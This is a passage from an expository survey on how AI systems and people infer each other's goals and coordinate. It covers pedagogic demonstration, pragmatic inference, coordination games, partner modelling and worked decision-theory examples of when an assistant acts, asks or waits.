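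The AI can also get around the ceiling by changing the situation. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a robot that steers toward states where the person's next action best distinguishes between their possible goals. In the balloon example, the AI might suggest a shop whose blue balloons are better than its red ones. Someone who wants "either colour" would then pick blue for their own benefit, and even a literal AI could learn the goal from that choice.

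### When teaching has a cost

The red and blue packs in the shop are equally good, so the pedagogic person gives up nothing by choosing the informative one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a case in which the person has to give something up to inform the AI. A person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1.

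An expert who ignores the robot makes two of whichever item is worth more, and makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02, slightly more than the 1.00 for one of each. But a robot that sees two staples concludes that staples are worth much more, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of both, worth 50. Making one of each therefore lowers the value of the expert's own items by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's by 4.1.

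When θ is below 0.5, making one of each is worthwhile if

1 + 50 ≥ 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ),

that is, if θ is at least 41/92. By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92. The person should therefore make one of each for any θ between about 0.45 and 0.55.

This example proves the paper's theorem that, in some games, when a robot responds optimally to an expert who demonstrates as if alone, the expert can do better by acting differently. A designer who assumes expert demonstrations should therefore expect experienced users to break that assumption.

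The average reward in this game rises only from 69 to about 69.3, because θ is seldom close enough to 0.5 for the teaching to matter. All of the gain comes from the person's side, since a robot that expected the person to teach would make the same items as the literal robot.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task in which a person first steers a robot around a grid and the robot then moves on its own. An expert steers straight to the place with the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the grid. A person who is trying to teach the robot also visits other good places. Across 500 random sets of rewards, the literal robot did better after teaching than after expert demonstrations.

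The literal robot learned most when it expected the person to be moderately rational. It could learn nothing from the person's route if it expected random behaviour. If it expected perfect behaviour, many different rewards would have led to the same route, so the person could not show the robot which one was correct.

### Policies that fit each other

If the person chooses actions according to how the AI will read them, and the AI reads them according to how the person chooses, the reasoning could go round forever. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, look for a pair of rules that already fit each other. At each step, the person chooses an action with probability

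P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)),

where b is the AI's belief about the goal, and the state s, the actions a_H and a_R and the goal θ are as in the assistance game. Q is the expected reward from then on, and β measures how rational the person is. The AI then updates its belief with the same formula:

b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) × b(θ).

The two rules depend on each other because Q includes the AI's future help, which depends on the new belief b′. A pair of rules that satisfies both equations at once is a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium. The algorithm looks for one at each step, working backwards from the end of the task. The person in this model teaches the AI only so far as a better-informed AI will be more helpful.

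Fisac and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. In one scenario, the person wants soup but the robot expects salad. On the second turn, the person waits instead of adding spinach. The pragmatic robot infers soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach. A literal robot sees the same actions but fails to infer soup, because it assumes the person acts as if the robot already knew the recipe.

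With four possible recipes and a fairly rational simulated person (β = 5), the equilibrium pair cooked the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal pair. With a very erratic person (β = 1), the equilibrium pair succeeded 29% of the time and the literal pair 24%. Even with a perfectly rational person, the literal pair reached only 71%. Both partners differ between the two pairs, so these results do not show how much each contributes. In larger cooking problems, Malik and colleagues also found that in the optimal solutions, the person taught through their actions and the robot interpreted those actions as teaching.

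This kind of equilibrium also requires more than rationality. The person must be able to estimate what the AI currently believes, and since there may be several equilibria, both sides must settle on the same one. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person can press a red or a blue button, and a robot can fetch a red or a blue object. "Red button means red object" is an equilibrium, but so is "red button means blue object". If the person follows one and the robot the other, the robot fetches the wrong object every time. People would probably match the colours, but nothing in the equations favours that choice.

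### Whether people teach

People act differently when someone is learning from them. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) asked some participants to reach a goal on a grid and others to show a partner where it was. Participants who were showing a partner more often took routes that ruled out the other possible goals early, on 1.82 of three scored trials per goal, compared with 1.05 for those who were only reaching the goal.

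In another of their experiments, participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Those showing the task to someone else visited more of the safe colours and sometimes stepped back and forth between safe tiles. They revisited a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people who were just doing the task. The two groups won about the same number of points. A standard learning algorithm, which assumed that people were only doing the task, inferred the tiles' values more accurately from the teaching routes than from the others.

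This is good news for a literal AI, because it can benefit from human teaching without recognising it as such. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, go further and argue that a literal AI is the safer choice when it is unclear whether people are teaching. They proved that in any game with a shared reward, the four pairs rank as follows:

1. Pedagogic person with pragmatic AI (1.00 in the balloon example).
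2. Pedagogic person with literal AI (0.80).
3. Literal person with literal AI (0.80).
4. Literal person with pragmatic AI (0.76).

Neighbouring pairs can tie, but the order never reverses. The pragmatic AI is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person, so the first pair does at least as well as the second. A pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal AI as a literal person would, so the second pair does at least as well as the third. The literal AI is the best response to a literal person, so the third pair does at least as well as the fourth.

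In the fourth pair, the AI treats a choice as a message when the person did not intend one. Milli and Dragan give the example of a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on grass. A person who does not mind might still take the pavement without thinking about the robot. A pragmatic robot concludes that the grass is forbidden, because someone who wanted to show that it was allowed would have walked on it.

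The ranking doesn't show how large the differences are. With the balloons, the pragmatic AI loses 0.04 if the person is literal and gains 0.20 if the person is pedagogic. If the person is pedagogic with probability q, the pragmatic AI earns 0.76 + 0.24q on average, which is more than 0.80 whenever q is above 1/6. Reading choices as messages therefore earns more on average even if only one person in five teaches. With other rewards, it could easily earn less.

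Milli and Dragan's evidence from people is harder to answer. They gave a literal and a pragmatic AI the routes that 60 people had taken in the coloured-tile experiment, and had each AI guess which of eight possible sets of tile values was the true one. The pragmatic AI did worst with people who were just doing the task, as the theorem predicts. But it also did slightly worse than the literal AI with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic AI had done better than the literal one with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly.

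Real teachers evidently differ from the modelled ones. Milli and Dragan found that the literal model fitted 30% of the people in the teaching group better than the pedagogic model did. But when they simulated a group with this mix, the pragmatic AI's accuracy fell only to 90%, still above the literal AI's. People must therefore also have departed from the model in other ways, which the literal AI handled better.

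Giving the pragmatic AI a model that predicted people more accurately did not help either. Milli and Dragan proved that a model can be better at predicting what people do and worse at inferring what they want. Their example has two goals and three actions. One action occurs only with the first goal, one only with the second, and one with both. Only the ambiguous action tests the inference, because the other two reveal the goal. The first model predicts the nine recorded choices better, giving them four times the probability that the second model does. But it treats the ambiguous action as equally likely under both goals, whereas the second model treats it as twice as likely under the second goal, where it does occur more often. The first model therefore gives the true goals a joint probability of 1/8, and the second model gives them a slightly higher one, 4/27.

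### A reply about control

Lazarski and Fisac answered this criticism in 2026. They argued that a pragmatic AI gives the person more control because it makes the outcome depend more on what the person does, even if the AI's model of the person is wrong.

In the balloon example, a person who wants only red gets a blue second pack from a literal AI whatever they choose, for a reward of 0. With a pragmatic AI, a literal person who wants only red gets it, for a reward of 1, but one who wants "either colour" earns 0.7 on average instead of 1. The literal AI's average reward across both goals is 0.04 higher because "either colour" is four times as common. However, the average reward for the goal it serves worse is 0, compared with 0.7 for the pragmatic AI. Noticing how the literal AI behaves doesn't help the person, but someone who notices that the pragmatic AI copies their colour can start to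 pick blue when they want either colour, and then gets the best order every time.

The reply does not refute Milli and Dragan's findings, which concern how accurately an AI infers a goal from a finished demonstration. The people in that experiment never saw the AI's conclusions and could not correct them. Control matters more when a task has many steps and the person can see what the AI is doing. But it helps only people who work out how the AI responds to them, and Lazarski and Fisac did not test whether people do this.

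If an AI could tell whether its partner was choosing words or actions to inform it, it would not have to assume that the partner was or wasn't. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models from 2025 on this ability. The models built block structures from written instructions, some of which left out a colour or a number. One speaker, Pia, left out a detail only when it matched the previous structure. The other, Lisa, also left out details that did not match, and guessing from context was wrong for eight of her 12 incomplete instructions.

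A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each question lost 5. With Pia, it was best to follow the context and never ask. With Lisa, following the context on an incomplete instruction would lose 3.3 points on average, while asking would earn 5. The models did not adapt to the speaker in this way. GPT-5.1 asked either speaker almost no questions and built 73% of the structures correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked each speaker about 12 questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 asked Pia 8.5 and Lisa 9.5 on average.

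Yet when the models rated their own confidence in a separate version of the task, all three were less confident about Lisa's incomplete instructions than about Pia's, although the difference for Claude was very small. They had picked up some evidence about how each speaker communicated, but did not use it when deciding whether to ask. In a similar task, people who asked any questions did so more often with Lisa (37% of trials) than with Pia (28%), even though nobody answered them.

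## How much modelling of the partner is enough

The pragmatic AI of Lazarski and Fisac reasons through four models, from a person who acts as if alone up to a robot that expects to be taught. The logic doesn't require stopping at four. A person who knew about that robot could plan around it, a cleverer robot could plan around that person, and so on. Two people who meet on a pavement and keep stepping to the same side have a small version of this problem, because each person's step depends on a guess about the other's, which depends on a guess about the first person's.

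### No number of confirmations gives certainty

Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, describe two friends, Agnes and Bertram, who are climbing a mountain by separate routes and plan to spend the night at the top. Each carries half the equipment, so it would be dangerous for either to be there alone. When the weather turns, Agnes texts Bertram to meet at the base instead. The signal is poor, so she can't be sure he got the text until he confirms it, and he can't be sure she got the confirmation until she confirms that.

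If some number of delivered messages made it completely safe to go to the base, there would be a smallest such number, n. The sender of the nth message does not know whether it arrived. If it didn't, only n − 1 messages were delivered, and going to the base is not safe. The sender therefore cannot be certain that going is safe, so no such number exists.

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that the friends can fail even if they settle for good odds instead of certainty. *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014) gives a version with simple numbers. Two generals face an enemy who is equally likely to be weak or strong. If the enemy is weak and both attack, each general earns 1. A general who attacks alone, or who attacks a strong enemy, loses 2. A general who stays put earns 0.

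Only the first general learns how strong the enemy is. If the enemy is weak, his computer emails the second general's computer, which automatically confirms. The first computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Suppose each message has a 1% chance of getting lost. Each general sees only how many messages his own computer sent, and then decides:

- If the first general's computer sent nothing, the enemy is strong and he stays put.
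- If the second general's computer received nothing, the enemy is strong with probability 1/1.01, or about 99%, so he also stays put.
- If the first general's computer sent one message and got no reply, either the message got lost (50.3%) or the reply did (49.7%). If the message got lost, the second general stays put. Attacking therefore earns at most 0.503 × (−2) + 0.497 × 1 = −0.51, and the first general stays put.
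- If the second general's computer sent one confirmation and heard nothing more, he faces the same odds about a partner who, as just shown, may well stay put. So he does too.

The argument repeats for every number of messages. Even after a thousand confirmations, both generals stay put and earn nothing, although they could have earned 1 each.

How much modelling is enough depends on the payoffs. If a general who attacked a weak enemy alone lost only 0.5, the first general could attack after sending one message and getting no reply, provided he expected the second to attack on receiving the message. He would earn 0.503 × (−0.5) + 0.497 × 1 ≈ 0.25 on average.

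The generals also have separate payoffs, whereas the partners in an assistance game share one reward. Suppose each general cared about the sum of the two original payoffs, and both followed the rule "attack once you know that the enemy is weak". After one unanswered message, the first general would attack, because he would expect −0.01 from attacking and −0.99 from staying put, which might leave his partner to attack alone. The pair would earn 0.98 on average, compared with 1 if no message ever got lost. Never attacking is also stable, because neither general gains by attacking alone. A pair with a shared reward can therefore coordinate with a single message, but only if both partners expect the same rule.

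### Why people coordinate anyway

Rubinstein found his own result hard to believe and suspected that people do not reason by mathematical induction. Strzalecki made this idea precise with level-k reasoning, which limits how many steps a player thinks ahead, much as the interactive POMDP limits nested beliefs. A level-0 player does not reason about the partner. Every other player does what is best against a partner one level lower or, in a variant called the cognitive hierarchy model, against a mixture of all the lower levels.

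Suppose a level-0 general always attacks. A level-1 general attacks whenever he knows that the enemy is weak. If the first general is level-2, he also waits for a confirmation, because a level-1 partner who received nothing would not attack. Higher levels may need more messages, but Strzalecki proved that under fairly general conditions the same finite number is enough for generals of every level to attack. Sophisticated players expect less sophisticated partners, who expect still less sophisticated ones, so the simplest players largely determine what everyone does. The result holds even if a few players can reason without limit.

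Strzalecki reports an experiment by Colin Camerer that fits this account. Players of a similar game at first coordinated after a certain number of messages, but as they repeated the game they needed more and more, until coordination became impossible. Practice seems to have brought them closer to Rubinstein's prediction and left them worse off.

People can also coordinate too readily. Bolander and colleagues ran three experiments with 802 participants. In their game, players needed common knowledge of a certain fact to get the best outcome, but that fact could never become common knowledge. Most players acted as if it had, even when they shared only a few levels of knowledge about what the other knew. They reported similar certainty in both cases and paid large penalties when they were wrong. Either they could not tell the difference, or they assumed that their partners couldn't. An AI agent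 that receives one "OK" from its owner should therefore not count on the owner to notice what is still unconfirmed.

Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025) write in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* that people often do not reason about other minds in everyday life. Someone asked by a colleague to open a window may get up without thinking, and wonder about the colleague's motives only after noticing that the colleague sits closer to it. In a negotiation game they discuss, the benefit of deeper reasoning diminished after three levels, both between artificial agents and when an agent played with a person. They advise designers to have an AI rely on scripts and simple rules by default, and reason about the partner's mind only when these are not enough.

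### Matching the partner's depth

Deeper reasoning about a partner can even make a pair perform worse. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents using the language model Llama 3.3 70B choose between A and B for 15 rounds without communicating. Each agent earned 5 points when their choices differed and nothing when they matched. In this study, a level-0 agent responds only to its partner's last choice, a level-1 agent predicts a level-0 partner, and a level-2 agent predicts a level-1 partner.

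Suppose both agents have just chosen A. A level-0 agent switches to B. A level-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. A level-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches to B. When the agents could remember only the previous round, the pairs scored as this reasoning predicts:

| Levels of the two agents | Next choices | Points out of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | B and B | 0 |
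| 0 and 1 | B and A | 75 |
| 0 and 2 | B and B | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | A and A | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | A and B | 75 |
| 2 and 2 | B and B | 0 |

If a level-1 agent with a level-0 partner thought one step further, its score would fall from 75 points to 0. The pattern was similar in more complicated tasks. Pairs that were one level apart cooked and delivered a soup in 44 to 51 steps on average, while the other pairs took 84 to 100 steps (the cut-off was 100).

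Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's level. At each step it predicts what a level-0, a level-1 and a level-2 partner would do, and it counts the wrong predictions for each level. One version always assumes its partner is at the level with the fewest errors. It scored 70 or 75 points with every fixed partner, but two copies of it scored 0 together because both kept revising their estimates in the same way. Another version picks a level at random, favouring those with fewer errors. Two copies of this version averaged 68 points because the randomness let them revise their estimates differently.

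Matching matters most when few combinations of actions work. Mu and colleagues also tried a game with three options, in which any two different choices earned points, and made the agents' choices more random. Mismatched pairs now averaged between 41 and 66 points, and pairs one level apart between 47 and 74. The agents had no way to agree on a rule such as "the first player takes A", which would have made their levels irrelevant. In the cooking task, an agent that had learned by trial and error averaged 49 steps across different partners, about the same as the two adaptive agents (48 and 49).

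The study had no human participants, and modelling a partner to the right depth may not be enough when the partner is a person. In *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind*, Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez paired people with agents in a simulated rescue. A medic and a firefighter each choose one of two rooms in a burning building, without communicating. Sometimes they save the most victims by splitting up, and sometimes by going to the same room, where the firefighter can hold back the flames for the medic.

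The agents were based on instance-based learning, a theory in which people choose by recalling how similar choices turned out, with more weight on recent ones. The level-1 agent learned which rooms gave good results and ignored its partner. The level-2 agent assumed that its partner was a level-1 agent, predicted that partner's choice, and picked the best room given that prediction. (Level 1 here roughly corresponds to level 0 in the study by Mu and colleagues.) In simulations, pairs with one agent of each level did best, especially when they had to split up.

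Seow and colleagues then analysed 194 people, each of whom played 90 rounds with one partner. They never saw what their partner chose, which was meant to keep them at level 1. On a scale where 1 is the best possible result in a round, people averaged 0.65 with the level-1 agent and 0.64 with the level-2 agent. Both scores left room for improvement, since people averaged 0.86 with an optimal partner and 0.54 with one that chose at random.

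The likely reason is that the level-2 agent predicted people badly. Its model of the person matched at most 65% of their choices, when guessing would match about half. So when the two should have split up, the agent would often have followed the person into the same room. Fitting the model to each individual raised the match to 80%, and in simulations this improved the level-2 agent's results in the rounds that required splitting up. But the researchers fitted the model to the same choices it then had to predict, and the simulations used recorded choices, which could not change in response to the agent. Some participants may also have reasoned about their partner even though they did not see its choices.

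### Why some assumption about the partner is unavoidable

If models of people are often wrong, an AI might do better to assume nothing and learn from experience what works. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, proved that no learning method can do this reliably with every partner. Their first example is a game that an AI and a partner play over and over, with these rewards:

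| | Partner plays b₁ | Partner plays b₂ | Partner plays b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI plays a₁ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| AI plays a₂ | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The partner is one of two types. The first plays b₁ as long as the AI plays a₁, but switches to b₃ forever if the AI ever plays a₂. The second plays b₂ as long as the AI plays a₂, but switches to b₃ forever if the AI ever plays a₁. Game theorists call such a policy a grim trigger.

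An AI that knows the partner's type earns 2 in every round. An AI that doesn't know has to guess with its first move. From then on, it can earn 2 per round if it guessed right and earns 1 if it guessed wrong. Choosing at random gives an average of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and no policy can guarantee more than this against both types. Learning doesn't help, because the AI learns the partner's type only by making the move that may limit it to 1 per round. Prior knowledge would raise the average. For example, if 80% of partners were of the first type, playing a₁ would earn 1.8.

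People are rarely this unforgiving, so Loftin and Oliehoek also considered partners who forgive every mistake. Whatever has happened so far, if the AI now commits to one action for good, its long-run average reward will be the same as if it had played that action from the start. They proved that even this is not enough. For any N of at least 3, there is a game with N actions per player and rewards between 0 and 1 in which every learning method has some forgiving partner with whom it falls short of the best fixed action by at least

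½ × ((N − 2)/N − δ)²

per round on average, where δ can be as small as one likes. With three actions the shortfall is about 0.06, with ten it is 0.32, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of actions grows.

The proof uses a game in which the pair earns 1 for choosing the same action and 0 otherwise. If the AI eventually settles on one action, the partner can play at random until the AI has almost certainly settled, and from then on cooperate only with the action the AI was least likely to settle on. If the AI never stops experimenting, the partner can work out how long the AI is likely to try each action and start cooperating only after that. The AI would earn 1 per round if it were more patient, but it keeps giving up too early. An AI that might either settle or keep experimenting faces a combination of the two problems.

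The theorem rules out a guarantee for every possible partner, but an AI may still do well with the partners it is likely to meet. To make the AI fail, a partner needs to know its learning method in detail and use that knowledge to frustrate it, which no ordinary colleague would do. The theorem doesn't apply if the AI can reliably tell how well an action works after a fixed length of time. In that case, known methods do as well in the long run as the best fixed action.

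But even some sensible partners break that condition. For example, a partner might always choose the action that would have done best against all the AI's past actions, weighted equally. If the AI has played a₁ for 1,000 rounds in the game above and then switches to a₂, it will get no reward for about another 1,000 rounds. An AI that gave up after 500 would never discover that a₂ also leads to a reward of 2. A person with long-standing habits could be just as slow to change.

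Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether the result still holds if both the AI and its partner must be programs that a computer can run, because for some learning methods their troublesome partner may not be such a program. They suggest assuming that partners adapt only in ways that make sense given their beliefs about the AI, perhaps up to a limited level of reasoning, but they give no learning method with guarantees for such partners. But it could be enough for the AI to assume something about the partner's behaviour, such as "this person adjusts within ten rounds", without attributing any goals or beliefs to them.

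### When an explicit model adds nothing

Modelling the partner is useful only if it can change what the agent does. In some rounds of the rescue game, one room held so many more victims that it was each player's best choice wherever the other went. An agent gains nothing by predicting its partner in these rounds. People did better in them than in rounds where both players had to go to the same room.

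A shared convention can also replace a model of the partner, as when the AI in the balloon example copies the person's colour. Establishing the convention may take some modelling. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe a counting task in which people had to think about their partner to find a joint strategy, but could then follow it without doing so, as long as the rules and the partner stayed the same.

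Partners who can talk can also exchange estimates until they agree. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a doctor and a predictive model. The model has learned from far more patients, but the doctor notices things that the data leave out, such as how a patient reacts to touch. The model estimates the probability of some outcome, the doctor replies with a different estimate, the model revises its own, and so on until the two estimates are close enough. Afterwards both learn what happened to the patient.

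The method requires each side's estimates to be calibrated given the other side's previous estimate. For example, among all the cases in which the doctor has just said 30% and the model answers 70%, the outcome should occur in 70%. The same must hold for every other pair of successive estimates, and for the doctor's replies to the model. Neither side has to predict what the other will say next, or know why the other said what it did.

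Calibration of this kind makes every disagreement useful. If the outcome occurs in 70% of those cases, the average squared error is 0.7 × 0.7² + 0.3 × 0.3² = 0.37 for the doctor's estimate of 30%, and 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for the model's estimate of 70%. The difference of 0.16 is the square of the 0.4 gap between the two estimates. Each round of disagreement reduces the error by at least a fixed amount, and since the error can't fall below zero, the disagreement can't go on for long.

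Collina and colleagues proved that, over enough cases, the partners' estimates come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds in all but a fraction δ of the cases. To agree within 10 percentage points in 90% of cases, they need at most 1/(0.1² × 0.1) = 1,000 rounds. If they exchange only the action each thinks best, such as a treatment, and stop when each finds the other's choice nearly as good as its own, the limit is 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds for the same ε and δ. These are worst cases, but even a tenth as many rounds would be too many for a doctor.

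The theorem extends a 1976 result by the economist Robert Aumann, who proved that two perfect Bayesian reasoners who start from the same probabilities must agree once their estimates are common knowledge. Collina and colleagues assume much less than perfect reasoning, and the two partners in their setting reach approximate agreement after finitely many messages. They also give an efficient way to turn any predictive model into one that is approximately calibrated in this sense, whatever the person says. The person must be calibrated too, and the theorems cannot establish whether real doctors are.

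Partners can also agree without having pooled what they know. Suppose each sees a different one of two coin tosses, and they have to estimate the probability that the coins match. Both say 50% and agree at once, although between them they know whether the coins match.

### Partner models that form through training

An agent may also develop a partner model that nobody designed, as agents did in an experiment by Mon-Williams and colleagues using the game Overcooked. These agents assigned jobs to their partners and kept track of the partners' speeds. Other results from the experiment show when such models form and what they are useful for.

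The agents were recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next in an internal memory. The researchers tested them in five kitchens, with combinations of speeds that were not used in training.

These agents made more soup than either a network without memory or a recurrent network trained with only one partner. They also gave their partners more time on whichever job the partner did faster, so they probably used what they remembered about the partner's speeds. The contents of their memory alone would not prove that they used this information.

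Mon-Williams and colleagues used linear decoders, or probes, to read a partner's speeds from the agents' memory. The probes did no better than chance at the start of a game and improved as it went on. Agents that could not assign jobs had trained with the full range of partners, but their memory held even less information about a partner's speed than that of the agent trained with a single partner. Training with many kinds of partner was therefore not enough to produce a good partner model. The agents formed one mainly when they could influence what the partner did, which is also when knowing the partner's speeds was most useful.

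The researchers also trained agents with partners who might change during a game. Halfway through a 600-step test, they replaced a partner who prepared ingredients quickly but served slowly with one who had the opposite strengths. In all three kitchens tested, soup production fell and then recovered as the agent moved the new partner to the other job. The agent's internal state also shifted toward the pattern it showed with partners of the second kind, so it was updating its model of the partner during the game.

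In a further experiment, the agents could not see their partner and perceived only their own position and direction, the square they stood on and what they were holding. The partners differed in how often they acted at random, from about 5% to 95% of the time. Blind agents that had trained with a variety of partners made 9.43 soups per game on average, compared with 5.8 for those that had trained with one partner and 1.08 for those without memory. An agent can therefore adapt to a partner from the effects of the partner's work alone, though these counts do not show what it remembers about the partner.

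These results come from one game with artificial partners. The probes tested for the partners' speeds, which are abilities rather than mental states, so the results are evidence of partner models but not of theory of mind. None of the partners formed expectations about the agent, so training never rewarded the agent for working out what its partner thought of it.

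## Inferring what the person wants, and choosing to act, ask or wait

An agent with an explicit model of its partner can first infer what the person probably wants from what they do and say, and then decide whether it knows enough to act. In small problems, both steps take only simple arithmetic. Predicting how people with a given goal behave is harder, and any error in that prediction carries over into the inference and the decision.

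### From actions to goals

To learn from an action, the AI needs its likelihood, meaning the probability that someone with a given goal would take it. The usual choice is the noisy-rational or Boltzmann rule, which Fisac and colleagues also used:

P(a | θ) = exp(β Q(a; θ)) / Σ_{a′} exp(β Q(a′; θ)).

Here Q(a; θ) is the value of action a to someone with goal θ, and β is again the person's rationality. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best action.

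In the trip example, suppose the AI has to book a hotel and can see the person's packing list. It starts by assigning a business trip and a holiday a probability of 0.50 each. A work shirt is worth 2 on a business trip and 1 on a holiday, and a beach shirt is worth 1 on a business trip and 2 on a holiday. With β = 1, a business traveller packs the work shirt with probability e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73, and a holidaymaker packs it with probability 0.27. One work shirt on the list raises the AI's probability of a business trip to 0.73, a second raises it to 0.88, and a third to 0.95.

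The AI's confidence depends as much on how rational it assumes the person is as on the shirts. An AI that assumed β = 3 would reach 0.95 after a single work shirt. The calculation also treats each shirt as independent evidence, so the AI will be overconfident if the person owns few beach shirts. Some actions suit several goals equally well, which limits what a literal AI can learn from even a perfectly rational person.

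### False beliefs and lack of skill

People act on their beliefs, which may be false. Suppose someone is equally likely to want tea or coffee. The tea used to be in the left cupboard and the coffee in the right, but a flatmate has swapped them. The person walks to the left cupboard. Assume that 90% of the time, people go to the cupboard where they think their drink is.

An AI that takes it for granted that the person knows about the swap gives tea a probability of only 0.10. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that the person hasn't noticed, the answer is very different:

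P(tea | left) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The AI can now help by mentioning that the tea has moved, but to work this out it had to consider combinations of a goal and a belief instead of goals alone. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum modelled this kind of joint inference in 2011 as part of a theory of how people understand one another. A coding agent in the online shop also needs to infer goals and beliefs together. The owner's request to retry timed-out payments is good evidence that the owner thinks the payments failed, but very poor evidence that the owner wants to charge customers twice.

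Lack of skill can mislead an AI in a similar way, because a mistake can look like a preference. Suppose the packing list shows a work shirt, a beach shirt and another work shirt. If the AI is sure that the person packs carefully (β = 3), the first two shirts cancel out and the third brings its belief in a business trip to 0.95. But careful people seldom pack such a mixture. Suppose the AI had thought it equally likely that the person packs at random (β = 0). Random packing produces this list with probability 0.125, while careful packing produces it with probability 0.043 on a business trip and 0.002 on a holiday. The belief in a business trip is then only

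(0.043 + 0.125) / (0.043 + 0.002 + 0.125 + 0.125) = 0.57.

More observations will not always resolve the AI's uncertainty. Someone who packs at random and someone who likes both shirts equally will produce the same kinds of list, however many the AI sees, so it can tell them apart only by asking or by assuming something in advance.

### Combining words with actions

A person's words are evidence of their goal, just as their actions are. In the earlier version of this example, 80% of business travellers and 10% of holidaymakers asked for a hotel near the convention centre, so the request multiplies the odds of a business trip by 8. One work shirt multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. Together, the request and the shirt raise even odds to about 22 to 1, a probability of 0.96. Multiplying the two factors is correct only if the words and actions don't depend on each other once the goal is fixed.

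Often they do depend on each other, because both come from the same plan. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, therefore infer the plan along with the goal. Their AI assumes that the person makes a joint plan for both partners, carries out their own part and expects the AI to do the rest. The person may also put a few steps of the plan into words. The AI then does the following:

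1. It lists possible goals and works out a joint plan for each, for several values of β.
2. It multiplies its belief in each combination by the probability of the person's actions under that plan.
3. It multiplies the result by the probability of what the person said, which a large language model estimates.
4. It takes the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over everything the person might want.

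A person who thinks in terms of a joint plan doesn't have to reason about what the AI thinks they think, so the nested models of the previous section are unnecessary.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also found a problem with the second step. If the AI treats its own past behaviour as part of the person's plan, it can infer from its own inaction that the person wants something that requires no help. To avoid this, it has to leave its own actions out of the evidence.

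The tests used 30 puzzles in which a person wants one of four gems, often behind locked doors, and the AI can fetch keys or open doors. In one puzzle, the person asks for a red key, and the AI works out from the person's movements which of three red keys to fetch. In another, the person asks for one red key but will need two, and the AI fetches both. On average, the AI gave the true goal a probability of 0.74. This fell to 0.55 when it used only the person's words and 0.31 when it used only their actions. People who judged the same puzzles averaged 0.67, and their suggestions for how to help correlated strongly with the AI's (0.96). However, the person being helped was simulated, and the list of goals was short.

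This AI never chooses to ask a question, because it picks each action as if it will learn the goal immediately afterwards and so would gain nothing by asking.

### Act, ask or wait

Suppose that booking the right hotel earns 1 point, booking the wrong one loses 1, and asking a question loses 0.2 for the person's time. If the AI assigns probability b to the more likely kind of trip, booking now earns b − (1 − b) = 2b − 1 on average. Asking always leads to the right hotel, so it earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The AI should therefore ask when 2b − 1 is less than 0.8, or when b is below 0.9. In this example, it should ask if the list has two or fewer work shirts and book if it has three.

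The threshold is higher when a mistake loses more points. If booking the wrong hotel lost 9 points, booking would earn 10b − 9, and the AI should ask until its belief reached 0.98. Reaching that belief would take four work shirts.

The AI can also wait for the person to pack another shirt. Say that each wait takes off 0.05. After two work shirts, when the belief is 0.88, there is a 68% chance that the next one will be a work shirt too. The AI could then book for an average of 0.905. Otherwise its belief would drop back to 0.73 and it would ask, for 0.80. Waiting therefore earns

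0.68 × 0.905 + 0.32 × 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.82,

slightly more than asking (0.80) or booking at once (0.76). With fewer shirts on the list, asking is still best, because the AI would probably have to wait too long.

If mistakes are easy to undo, the AI can act and let the person correct it. Suppose changing a wrong booking lowers the score by only 0.3 in total. Then even an AI with no idea which trip the person wants averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 by booking first, which is better than asking. Experienced users of Claude Code seem to work in roughly this way. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users approve each step, while experienced ones let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

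### What a question is worth

The general form of this rule comes from decision theory. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the value of acting now as

V(b) = max_a Σ_θ b(θ) U(θ, a),

where U(θ, a) is the reward for action a if the goal is θ. The value of information of a question q is then

VoI(q) = Σ_y P(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b),

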